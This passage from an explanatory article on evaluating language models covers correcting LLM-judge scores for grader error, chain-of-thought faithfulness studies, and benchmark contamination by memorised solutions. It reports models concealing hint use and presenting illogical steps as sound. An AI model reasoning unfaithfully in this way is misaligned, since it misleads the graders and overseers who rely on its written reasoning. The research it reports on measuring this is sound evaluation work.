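of them. A real improvement from 68% to 95% would therefore look like one from 59% to 77%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that such graders overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. For this grader, the change comes at a true accuracy of about 42%.

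Researchers can solve the equation for θ to correct the score, but they need good estimates of the grader's error rates. A grader that catches six out of seven wrong solutions could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%. Better models may also make errors that are harder to spot, which would lower the detection rate as errors became rarer. Researchers therefore need a new sample of expert grades for each generation of models, with enough wrong solutions to measure the detection rate.

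### The text and the process behind it

A rubric grades the text a model produces, which may not record how the model reached its answer. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. They call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) points out that faithfulness has no single agreed definition and that different ways of measuring it give different results.

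One common test puts a hint about the answer in the prompt and checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an acknowledgment rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1. It also cites a finding that models trained to reason at length are substantially more faithful than others, and evidence that a model's private reasoning may be more faithful than the output it shows. Graders usually see only the final output, so they may be reading the less faithful of the two.

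A careful grader can catch some unfaithful reasoning from the text alone. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. The models sometimes reached the right answer through a clearly illogical step that they presented as sound. A grader can spot such a step, but if a model takes its answer from a hint and then writes a valid proof, the grader can't detect this from the proof.

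That second case does no harm when judging soundness, since a proof is valid however the model found it. It matters when the grade is used to measure the model's ability to solve new problems, because a model that remembers a solution can produce the same text and earn the same grade as one that works it out. Hadhoud and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing contests that the major public programming sites don't host, though some of the problem statements may still have been available online.

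Their experiment shows that the written plan affects the program. On average, the models solved far more problems with the official editorial than with their own, so they evidently used the text when they wrote the code. Neither the rubric nor the tests can show how the models arrived at their own plans.
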